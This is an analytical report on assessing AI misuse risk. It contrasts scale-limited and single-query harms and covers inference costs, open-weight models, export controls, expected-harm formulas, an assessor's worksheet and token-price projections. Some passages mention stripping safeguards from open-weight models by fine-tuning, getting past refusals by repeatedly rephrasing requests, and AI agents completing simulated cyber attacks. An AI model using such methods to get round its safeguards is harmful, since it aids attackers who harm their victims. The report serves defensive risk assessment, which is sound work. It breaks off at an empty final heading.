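# Scale-limited and single-query harms in assessing AI misuse risk

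## What the two kinds of harm are and why the difference matters

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to do harm, such as defrauding people, breaking into computers, spreading propaganda or building weapons. Some misuse does its damage through volume, while other misuse needs only a few answers, if they are good enough. An assessor has to know which kind they are dealing with, because attackers face different obstacles in each case, and different safeguards could stop them.

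Someone who runs a network of fake accounts to sway a referendum needs tens of thousands of posts, spread over many accounts that look like different people, because a single post achieves almost nothing. Anything that reduces the number of posts shrinks the campaign. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Puri (2026) puts the well-documented automated campaign around the Brexit vote at about 50,000 to 100,000 posts.

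An intruder who wants to get into a power company's network needs one working exploit, meaning code or a sequence of inputs that uses a software flaw to gain access. A second exploit for the same flaw would help very little, and ten thousand failed ones would not help at all.

The fake accounts are an example of a scale-limited harm, one whose size depends mainly on how many outputs an attacker can produce and deliver. The break-in is an example of a single-query harm, where one or a few sufficiently capable answers supply the missing input. (The name is a little too neat. In practice the "single query" is often a long session or many attempts.)

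### Inference, tokens and open weights

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). The weights alone are enough for others to use the model, and nobody can take the release back.

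This matters for misuse because a company that sells access to a closed model can refuse a request, count requests and shut an account. It can do none of this for a copy running on someone else's machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models, for example by fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. If one person shares such a model, others can use it without having to remove the safeguards themselves. Once weights are public, the obvious remaining constraint is the hardware needed to run them.

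### Where the distinction comes from

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues drew the distinction in 2023. Their paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argues that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. The distinction is part of their reply to the objection that misuse would stay rare even after release, because few people have both the skill and the computing power to download, run and modify a highly capable model (section 3.1.2).

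They conceded that running a model at very large scale, with many inferences, takes a great deal of computing power, but replied that an attacker may not need large scale. In some domains a few inferences might be enough. Their example was a malicious actor who has to find only one critical vulnerability to disrupt critical infrastructure. They called this "conceivable" and cited no case of it. They also expected the hardware barrier to weaken as chips and algorithms improved, and the skills barrier to weaken as more people learned to work with these models.

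The cost figures from Seger and colleagues are out of date, but they still illustrate the problem. They are for the largest version of Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in July 2023. Meta reported that training it took about 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which comes to between $1.7 million and $3.4 million at $1 to $2 an hour. The finished model took up about 129 gigabytes, too much for one 80-gigabyte chip, so a user had to rent two, at about $4 an hour for the pair. A 750-word prompt cost an estimated 0.2 to 6 cents.

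At 30 words each, a hundred thousand posts from the fake accounts would total three million words, the equivalent of 4,000 such prompts. If writing posts cost the same per word as the prompt estimate, the text for a Brexit-sized campaign would have cost somewhere between $8 and $240 in 2023. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of accounts, targeting and avoiding detection, but it suggests that "very large scale" begins well above the size of some campaigns that people already regard as large.

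### The claim that scale is the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits the harm, so that more of any other input adds little. The claim being tested is that the bottleneck for AI misuse is the capacity to run models in bulk. Its defenders would argue roughly that publishing a model's weights doesn't give people the hardware to run it. Damage at scale takes a lot of inference, which requires either owning hardware or paying for a service. Both cost money, and sellers and governments can watch who buys them and turn some buyers away. On this view, serious misuse stays with a small number of well-resourced actors, whom authorities have the best chance of noticing.

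Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk at the frontier among well-resourced actors. (Z.AI releases open models, so it has a stake in the question.) They limit this claim to the largest models and accept that models that are cheap to run also take less effort to misuse. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) notes that most AI deployments, particularly large ones, run on clusters owned by cloud companies. Those companies could detect a harmful deployment, identify the customer behind it and shut it down, even when the model is open.

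Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made a related argument, which TIME reported in July 2024. He expects governments and institutions with more computing power to keep bad actors with less of it in check, as long as everyone has similar generations of models. That is plausible for spam, where filter developers and spammers have competed for decades, but much less so for weapons. Puri points out that using AI to design and deploy a bioweapon may be far easier than using it to produce a vaccine and get it to a population, even if the defenders have more computing power.

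The most ambitious version comes from Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). It goes further than the others because every answer would cost more, including the one answer that the intruder needs. Ord considers a future in which training runs stop growing and new abilities come from letting a model reason for longer, which uses far more inference on each task. Someone who stole or downloaded the weights would still have to pay for that reasoning, so open weights would be less useful and also less dangerous.

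This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. Ord also describes another future, in which developers use the extra inference during training to teach the next model to reproduce the results directly. The developer has then already paid for that inference, and anyone who downloads the model benefits. And even in the first future, Ord notes, a user can apply a very large multiple of the normal inference to a small number of important tasks. High running costs therefore hold back an attacker who must pay for a million tailored messages much more reliably than one who needs a single exploit.

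### Policies that lean on the claim

Several policies rest at least partly on this reasoning. Most of the recent ones are export controls from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department.

- **Memory chips.** In announcing controls on high-bandwidth memory, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) described it as "critical to both AI training and inference at scale".
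- **Processors for China.** BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licences for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, on conditions that include limits on the computing that the receiving site rents out for training and inference.
- **Remote access.** BIS (2026) announced a further rule in November to stop customers from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries.
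- **Provider monitoring.** Under proposals of this kind cloud companies would check or report heavy users, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that they could estimate each customer's computing use from data they already hold for billing.
- **Training-compute thresholds.** These rules apply duties to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the US executive order of 2023.

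None of these policies targets only everyday misuse, and the export controls mostly concern competition between states. The remote-access rule, for example, has a threshold far above what everyday misuse seems to need. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies once a data centre gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of chip power. The January licensing policy covers chips rated below 21,000 units each, so reaching the limit would take more than 570 of them. Puri estimates that ten older Nvidia V100 chips would exceed the needs of every disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaign in a set of simulations. The simulations assume that models under 30 billion parameters can do the work, which Puri concedes is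 not fully proven, but the gap between ten chips and 570 leaves room for a fair amount of error.

There is also a mismatch between controls on bulk inference and their purpose. BIS's 2024 announcement lists a lower barrier to developing cyberweapons and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons among the dangers of advanced AI. Help of that sort may require only a few good answers, which such controls do little to stop.

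Training-compute thresholds have a looser connection to the claim. They treat a large training run as a sign of a dangerous model, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that they typically encode no assumptions about inference at all. Ord offers a rule of thumb for what that omission costs:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations falls below both legal thresholds. If it uses 10,000 times the usual inference, which is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the sum is 24 + 2.8 = 26.8. It then performs roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, which is above both thresholds. Many techniques stop improving well before they can use that much inference, so the formula gives an upper range more than a forecast.

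Small models fall below the thresholds in a simpler way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that rules tied to computing power offer few ways to control models that people download and adapt on consumer hardware. It adds that the old assumption that only large actors could make real use of open weights is becoming less true. Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Reuters covered on its release in August 2026, is designed to carry out multi-step tasks on a Mac or on a PC with a single graphics card.

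### What a wrong label costs

If a provider treats exploit writing as a problem of volume and caps each customer at a thousand requests a day, the cap won't affect an intruder who needs only five good answers. The provider will have spent money and annoyed its heaviest legitimate customers without reducing the risk.

The opposite mistake is to treat a mass campaign as a problem of dangerous answers and train the model to refuse them. Most messages in such a campaign look harmless. Puri gives the example of a telephone fraud script, which can sound much like an ordinary telemarketing script. A filter that reads one message at a time finds little evidence of misuse in each, so a million of them pass through. The harm comes from the number of messages and from what the sender does with the replies.

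A regulator also can't make up for a wrong label by tightening the limit. Puri compared the simulated campaigns with ordinary scientific and business uses of AI and found that the ordinary uses needed more computing power. A single academic biomedical experiment used enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so a limit low enough to stop the fake accounts would also stop that experiment.

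The two labels mark the ends of a range, and many real cases fall between them. Mass surveillance is close to the scale-limited end, since watching twice as many people takes about twice the work. The Brexit campaign is further from that end than it sounds, because it used a modest number of posts. Exploit writing can fall in the middle. If a model has to try thousands of approaches before one works, an attacker who needs only one success still has to pay for the failed attempts. Help with a pathogen may take very few answers, but the attacker still needs a laboratory to use them. A case can also move along the range as models improve, because a task that takes a weak model ten thousand attempts may take a stronger one three.

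## Writing down what a misuse pathway needs

An assessor can place a case on that range by writing down its misuse pathway, the full chain of steps from the attacker's aim to the harm, and putting a rough number on each step. The chain has to include the steps AI does not perform. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that some misuse is feasible only when the attacker has more than a model. For example, a design for a new toxin can cause harm only after someone obtains the ingredients and makes it, and an influence campaign needs accounts that look authentic.

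### Listing the steps

The easiest way to write down a misuse pathway is to start from the harm and work backwards, asking at each step what must have happened just before. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) borrows this approach from engineering, where analysts use it to trace the causes of a system failure.

The assessor will later multiply the probabilities of the steps together, so every unnecessary step makes the harm look less likely than it is. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out steps that are helpful to the attacker but not essential, and they avoid counting the same obstacle twice. They split a step until an expert could estimate each part. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of a model's abilities. But splitting also commits the assessor to particular routes, and the attacker may take another.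 A stage is better left whole if there is good data on how often it succeeds.

For a fraud campaign, the steps might be to collect addresses, write the messages, deliver them, answer the people who reply and receive the money. A model could do the writing and the answering. The assessor marks those steps, then notes how many outputs each one needs and how many tokens each output takes. The count should cover what the model reads as well as what it writes. (To answer the tenth email in an exchange, a model usually has to read the other nine again.)

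Each step also needs an estimate for the same attacker without AI, because uplift is the difference between the two. Murray and colleagues take these baseline estimates from historical rates and incident reports, and ask an expert to review them. As a check, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result comes from one reviewer in one field, but it suggests that such estimates aren't arbitrary.

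Estimates of what AI adds are less certain. For a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one kind of attack. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. It makes sense to write the lowest and highest plausible values beside each best guess, with a wide range for quantities.

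### Two formulas for expected harm

For a harm that comes from volume, the assessor needs one formula for the damage and another for the cost of running the model:

expected harm = outputs × share delivered × success rate × harm per success

inference bill = outputs × tokens per output × price per token

The success rate here is the fraction of delivered outputs that get the attacker what they want.

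The figures in this example are invented. A fraudster sends a million messages of 500 tokens each, using a model that costs $1 per million tokens. The 500 million tokens cost $500. Delivery at one cent per message adds $10,000, for a total of $10,500. If the token price fell tenfold, inference would cost $50 and the total would fall by only about 4%, to $10,050.

Now suppose that 20% of the messages get past the filters and that one recipient in 5,000 loses $400. The fraudster takes $16,000 from 40 victims, for a profit of $5,500. If the token price rose tenfold, the total cost would be $15,000 and the campaign would still make $1,000. If instead better filters halved the share delivered, the takings would fall to $8,000 and the campaign would lose $2,500.

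The result depends heavily on the delivery price. If sending a message cost almost nothing, or if each message led to a conversation of 50,000 tokens, inference would be the main expense. Token prices have been falling, so an assessor should date every figure.

For a harm that turns on a few answers, the formula is different:

expected harm = chance of a usable answer × chance the remaining steps succeed × harm of the event

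Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a usable answer and a 5% chance of completing everything else, and that the event would do $20 million of damage. The expected harm is $600,000. A model that always gave a usable answer would raise it to only $1 million. Doubling the chance that the remaining steps succeed would raise it to $1.2 million, even with the original model. The token price isn't in this formula and matters only indirectly, because an attacker with cheaper tokens can make more attempts at a usable answer.

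Both formulas describe a single campaign or a single attempt. For a yearly figure, the assessor multiplies by the number of attackers and by how often each of them tries. This can matter a good deal, since a cheap and easy tool may bring in new attackers without making any one of them more likely to succeed. When Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, they looked at the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. All of these contributed to the estimated increase in risk, and none played the key role throughout. (They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.)

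### Finding the bottleneck

One way to find the step that limits the harm is to compare the estimated costs of the steps. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the days of work and direct expenses needed to repeat each phase of thirteen well-known cyberattacks without AI. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total cost. Weaponisation, which means preparing the malicious code or file, averaged about 36% of the cost, reconnaissance about 19%, and delivery about 8%.

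These figures show where AI could save an attacker the most. In the invented fraud campaign, inference makes up just under 5% of the cost and delivery makes up the rest, so by the same rule inference is not a bottleneck.

Cost can be a misleading measure, though, because a step that is cheap for an expert may be out of reach for everyone else. Murray and colleagues put more weight on the likelihood of each step, which they think may work across more kinds of risk. When the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, the least likely step has the most room to raise the expected harm. Raising a step's probability from 90% to 100% increases the expected harm by only 11%, whereas raising it from 5% to 100% multiplies the harm by twenty. A very impressive model may therefore make little difference if it helps only with a step that was already likely to succeed.

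### When volume can buy capability

An attacker whose model usually fails can simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a success rate of one in 1,000, a thousand attempts give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Three thousand attempts give about 95%.

The same reasoning gives the expected cost of one correct answer, which *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines as the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. At ten cents an attempt and one success in 1,000 attempts, a correct answer costs $100 on average. If the success rate is zero, the expected cost is infinite, so no budget is large enough to get one.

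Repeated attempts can close the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct a set of real software issues to fix. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt each.

But the formula overestimates success if the assessor uses an average success rate. If the DeepSeek model had a 15.9% chance of solving each issue, it would have solved practically all of them in 250 attempts. It solved only 56% because some issues were fairly easy for it and others almost impossible. The gap was wider in Brown and colleagues' results for a much smaller model, Gemma-2B, which solved 0.02% of a set of programming problems on the first try. The formula predicts about 86% after 10,000 tries, but the model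 solved 7.1%. Pythia, another family of small models, solved none of these problems in 10,000 tries. An assessor therefore needs the success rate for the particular task the attacker faces rather than a benchmark average.

### The cost of checking an answer

A thousand attempts are useful only if the attacker can find the good one. Every attempt needs a check, so the cost of checking belongs in the sum:

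cost per usable answer = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ success rate

If each attempt costs ten cents and one in 1,000 succeeds, a usable answer takes $100 of inference on average. Checking every attempt at one cent each brings the total to $110. If each check instead costs $500 in materials and labour, the total is $500,100, and the token price hardly matters.

Brown and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help when there is no reliable way to check the answers. They had a small Llama model answer mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts, and for 98.44% with 10,000. But the usual ways of picking an answer, such as taking the most common one, were right for only 40.50% of the problems with 100 attempts and 41.41% with 10,000.

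McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested newer models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, the models could submit answers repeatedly. This raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates the benefit to an attacker with no answer key, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, and the attacker wouldn't know which one to use.

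Telling the models whether they were right made less difference on a software benchmark and no statistically clear difference on three others. On the software and mathematics tasks, this is probably in part because the models could already run code and see the results. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the models had no such tools and often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

A check that sometimes passes wrong answers also makes repeated attempts less useful. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right, and the check passes every right answer along with 1% of the wrong ones. Only about one in eleven of the answers that pass will be right, and making more attempts does not change that proportion. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that an imperfect check therefore limits accuracy, however many attempts are made. In mathematics,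 *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports more of these false passes on harder problems, where a struggling attacker would most need the check to work.

Attackers can test software exploits relatively easily. Someone writing an exploit can run it against their own copy of the program and see whether it works, often within seconds. The tests are imperfect, and Brown and colleagues found inconsistent test results for 11.3% of their software issues. But the tests cost little, and a machine can run them for hours unattended.

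Nothing comparable exists for laboratory work. A test there uses up materials and may take days or weeks, and a failed result often doesn't show which step went wrong. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that extra inference seems to help most where a model can check its own work, as in code and cyber tasks, and suggests that it may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. AISI did not test laboratory work, so the contrast is inferred from what laboratories are like rather than measured directly.

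### Three tests

The assessor can now change one thing at a time and see how the expected harm responds.

An assessment can start by supposing that the attacker has ten times the inference budget and the same model. If the harm also grows about tenfold, inference is the bottleneck and limits on bulk use may work. If the harm barely grows, the bottleneck is somewhere else. A result in between often means that the attacker gains some capability from the extra volume.

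AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* provides real figures for this test. It evaluated models on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack took 32 steps, and on a smaller industrial system. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, which is useful to an attacker but far less than tenfold. In the invented fraud campaign, a bigger inference budget would not increase the number of messages sent, because the fraudster couldn't pay to deliver more. The extra tokens would help only if longer reasoning or research produced messages that fooled more people.

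The next step is to keep the budget fixed and improve the model. If harm rises sharply, capability is the bottleneck. The assessor should then ask who can get the stronger model, and should expect the assessment to go out of date with each new release. If harm changes little, the current model is probably good enough for its part of the job, and the limit is in the steps that AI doesn't perform.

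In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This improvement over eighteen months of model releases was far larger than the improvement from using ten times as many tokens. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview has since completed both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

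These two tests can interact, because newer models tend to get more out of extra tokens. AISI estimates that, on its shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes the best current models from tasks that need about two hours of skilled human work to tasks that need about 14. An assessor who tries the better model only on a small budget could miss most of the improvement.

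The last test is to suppose that inference is free. The fraudster would save $500 but still need $10,000 for delivery, so the harm would hardly change. This pathway therefore doesn't support the idea that the cost of running models holds misuse back. If free inference would greatly increase the harm in another pathway, the token price is a barrier there, and the assessor should worry about how long that barrier will last.

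When the harm depends on a few answers, free inference allows unlimited attempts. An attacker with some chance of success and a reliable, cheap way to check answers will eventually get a usable one. If the model has no chance of producing one, more attempts do not help, and if the check passes wrong answers, the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe still applies. In every case, the remaining steps are as hard as before. Free inference can also be slow, since an attacker with one graphics card can generate only a limited number of tokens a day.

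### Where assessors go wrong

Counting queries is a common mistake, because the cost depends on tokens. AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. One request that sets off a week's work could therefore use more tokens than the one million fraud messages in the invented example, which used 500 million in total. Under a cap on the number of requests, the fraudster would still count as a million times heavier a user.

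Another mistake is to leave out the failed attempts. An assessor who sees one successful run that cost ten cents may write down ten cents, when the attacker should expect to pay $100 for one success. An assessor can also make the opposite mistake by trying a model a few times on a small budget and concluding that it can't do the task. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were beyond every model until the budget reached 10 million tokens or more.

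Refusal rate is also a poor measure of capability, though assessors sometimes use it as one. It measures how often a model declines requests, which is little guide to how good its answers would be if it complied. A model that never refuses may still give useless answers. Refusals and filters are also easy to remove once a model's weights are public, and even when they stay in place, repeated attempts can get past them. If a model refuses 99% of the time and each rephrased request has an independent chance of success, a hundred tries have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, unless the provider notices and closes the account. It is better to measure capability on a version with the refusals removed and to record the safeguards separately.

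### The worksheet

Each copy of the worksheet covers one attacker and one pathway. Estimates should include a low, a best and a high value, with a date for anything that involves a price or a particular model. The assessor fills in line 5 or line 6, depending on which formula fits, or both if the case falls between the two.

| Line | What to write down | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attacker and harm | Who is attacking, what they want, and the unit of harm | |
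| 2. Steps | Every necessary step in order, with the AI steps marked | |
| 3. Inference | Outputs, tokens per output including failed attempts, price per token, total bill | |
| 4. Other inputs | Accounts, delivery, skills, materials, equipment, and what they cost | |
| 5. Volume formula | Outputs × share delivered × success rate × harm per success | |
| 6. Few-answer formula | Chance of a usable answer × chance the remaining steps succeed × harm of the event | |
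| 7. Without AI | The same estimate for an attacker who has no model | |
| 8. Checking | How the attacker tells a good answer from a bad one, the cost per check, and how often it is wrong | |
| 9. Ten times the inference | Change in expected harm with the same model | |
| 10. A better model | Change in expected harm with the same budget, small and large | |
| 11. Free inference | Change in expected harm, and what still limits it | |
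| 12. Judgement | The bottleneck, and whether the harm is scale-limited, single-query or in between | |

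## Estimating what the inference costs now and later

The right price per token to enter in the worksheet depends on how capable a model the attacker needs. If last year's capabilities are enough, the attacker pays the fixed-capability price, which is the cost of reaching a given level of performance with whichever model is cheapest at the time. The frontier price is the cost of running the most capable model available at the time, and it applies when the attacker needs something that only the newest models can do.

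The price of a fixed level of capability has been falling fast, while the price of frontier capability has been rising. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, give an example of how both can happen. Suppose the price of a token falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens. The new best score then costs ten times what the old best score did, even though the old score now costs a tenth of what it used to. An assessor who applied the wrong trend here would misestimate the cost by a factor of a hundred.

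### How fast a given level of performance gets cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks on dozens of models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price from the cheapest provider they could find. They took past prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks the AI market. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering tasks).

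To separate the passage of time from the improvement in models, they used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much a model's score and the date each contributed to the cost of running the benchmark. The effect of the date shows how much the cost fell in a year for models with the same score. Their main results leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cared only about those two things would have no reason to choose it.

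The cost fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year on the science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and about 11.7 a year on the mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. Their best estimate for software engineering was 4.7, but it came from only 13 data points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall at all. This uncertainty matters for assessing misuse because software engineering is the closest of the three to writing exploits.

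They also estimated how much of the fall came from better algorithms. They looked only at open-weight models, because anyone can sell access to these and competition should keep the price close to the cost of running them. On the science questions, the cost for these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a little over 3 for algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and more efficient model designs. The mathematics problems gave almost the same result.

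This threefold figure is useful because it describes what would continue if chips stopped getting cheaper, but it is shaky because it rests on a small set of open models over a short period, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of how quickly training has become more efficient and uses a range equivalent to about 1.5 to 7.5 times a year.

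How fast the cost falls also depends heavily on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues divided models into bands by their science scores, the cost of reaching the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year, and that of the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. A new, expensive ability can therefore become much cheaper within months, while the cost of one that has been around for years may not fall much further. This hardly matters for the fake accounts in a referendum campaign, since the text was already cheap in 2023.

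Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by 3 to 18 times a year. In the most extreme case that they mention, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a high-effort version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. The price per token has not done much to offset this at the top of the market. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices for the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, while prices for flagship models showed almost no trend. (Du counted only models above $5 per million input tokens as flagships, which limits how far their prices could fall.)

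### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had earlier estimated that prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues round this to 10 to 1,000. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the price for that level of performance fell by a factor of 40 a year.

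The most important of the three reasons Gundlach and colleagues give for their lower figures, for an assessor, is that they measured the cost of finishing the benchmark, while Epoch AI tracked the price of a token. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens. If a model's tokens cost half as much but it uses four times as many, the total cost doubles.

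They also had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark. Some of Epoch AI's trend lines pass through only four models, so one very cheap release can make a line much steeper.

Their remaining reason is that Epoch AI's data go back to 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast because the market was new. This is less convincing because Epoch AI reported that its fastest drops came in the last year of its data, which overlaps with the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. Epoch AI did warn that those drops might not persist.

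An attacker has to pay for a finished task, so a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in price is the better starting point. One estimate is much lower. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected about 21,000 list prices and found that the price of a token from a model of given quality fell by about 40% a year, a factor of only 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. The price did not fall between January and July 2026.

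Part of the difference is that Zhu was building a price index, which has to cover the whole market, while someone planning an attack can buy the cheapest model that works. But Zhu reports that even the cheapest models at each level fell in price more slowly than earlier studies had found. Zhu also looked for a fall in the cost of a completed task and could not establish one, but had data for only 14 of the 87 models that a newer Epoch AI study had used to estimate a roughly 13-fold annual fall since 2023.

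### Projecting a price

To project a cost, the assessor divides today's figure by the annual factor once for each year:

future cost = cost today ÷ (annual factor)^years

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses the example of a difficult software job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. The table adds two slower rates to that example. The slowest, 1.7, is both Zhu's estimate and the rate Gundlach and colleagues found in their lowest band.

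| Annual factor | Cost today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 1.7 | $50,000 | about $29,400 | about $17,300 |

It is often more useful to ask when a particular attacker will be able to afford the task:

years until affordable = log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(annual factor)

An attacker with $1,000 would have to wait about 1.7 years at the fastest rate in the table, 2.4 years at the middle rate and 7.4 years at the slowest. The estimated wait depends far more on the choice of rate than on the precision of the starting price.

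The projection should start from the cost of a usable answer and reduce only the inference part of that cost. It also assumes that the attacker keeps switching to newer models, because the price of any one model usually changes little after its release. Zhu followed the same models from month to month and found that their list prices fell by only about 7% a year. An attacker whose method works with only one model will therefore miss most of the saving. An assessor who judges the trend by the price of last year's model will also miss most of the fall in cost.

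### Ord's argument and Denain's reply

These projections bear on Ord's argument that open weights become less dangerous if new abilities come from heavy inference, because whoever downloads the model must pay for that inference on every task. Ord wrote in early 2025, after reports that leading companies were getting disappointing results from ever larger training runs, and OpenAI had just shown that its o1 model solved more hard mathematics problems when it used more computing power on each one. Ord considers a case in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the inference used on each task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was already falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would cost much more than training at the scale on which companies use leading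 models. The rise in frontier costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured supports Ord's premise.

Denain, the Epoch AI researcher who wrote the February 2026 article with the $50,000 example, was replying to a later post by Ord. Ord argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so users keep paying for the gains. Denain largely accepts this account of new abilities and agrees that the cost can be significant at first, but disagrees about how long it stays high. Ord had looked at the cost of running models that were the best available at release, and such figures can't show what the same performance costs a year later.

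Denain describes several ways the cost comes down. Developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's reasoning (distillation). Newer models can also reason more concisely, as Claude Sonnet 4 does compared with Sonnet 3.7. Engineers find ways to produce each token with less computation, and new chips do more computation per dollar.

Denain's main example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same level with about 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so an assessor who looked only at token prices would have seen a rise, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. At that pace it would fall about fivefold in a year, which is at the lower end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues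 found.

Denain has doubts about this trend too. There is probably a size below which a model can't have strong general abilities, however well its developers train it. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle, meaning they fail more easily on unfamiliar tasks. They also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in cost may come from how people measure it.

Zhu provides some evidence for that last concern. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test showed patterns consistent with models having seen the questions during training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models. But under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, it roughly halved the measured contribution of better models to the fall in price. Under the third, the effect was smaller and much less certain. A cheap model that matches last year's best score may therefore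 not match last year's best model on an attacker's task. An assessor should test the cheap model on the steps in the pathway before relying on its lower price.

Ord is right about the newest abilities and Denain about those that are a year or two old. Suppose that a new ability costs $3,000 per task and an attacker needs to use it 10,000 times, for a total of $30 million on the day it appears. Two years later, the total would be $1.2 million if prices fell fivefold each year, or $300,000 if they fell tenfold. The expense would stop most criminal groups from using the ability this way in the first year, but might stop few of them by the third. An attacker who needed to use it only once could pay the $3,000 on the first day.

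Open weights shorten this period of protection further. Open-weight models usually match closed ones only after a delay, so the cost of an ability has often been falling for months by the time anyone can download a model that has it.

### Prices in the second half of 2026

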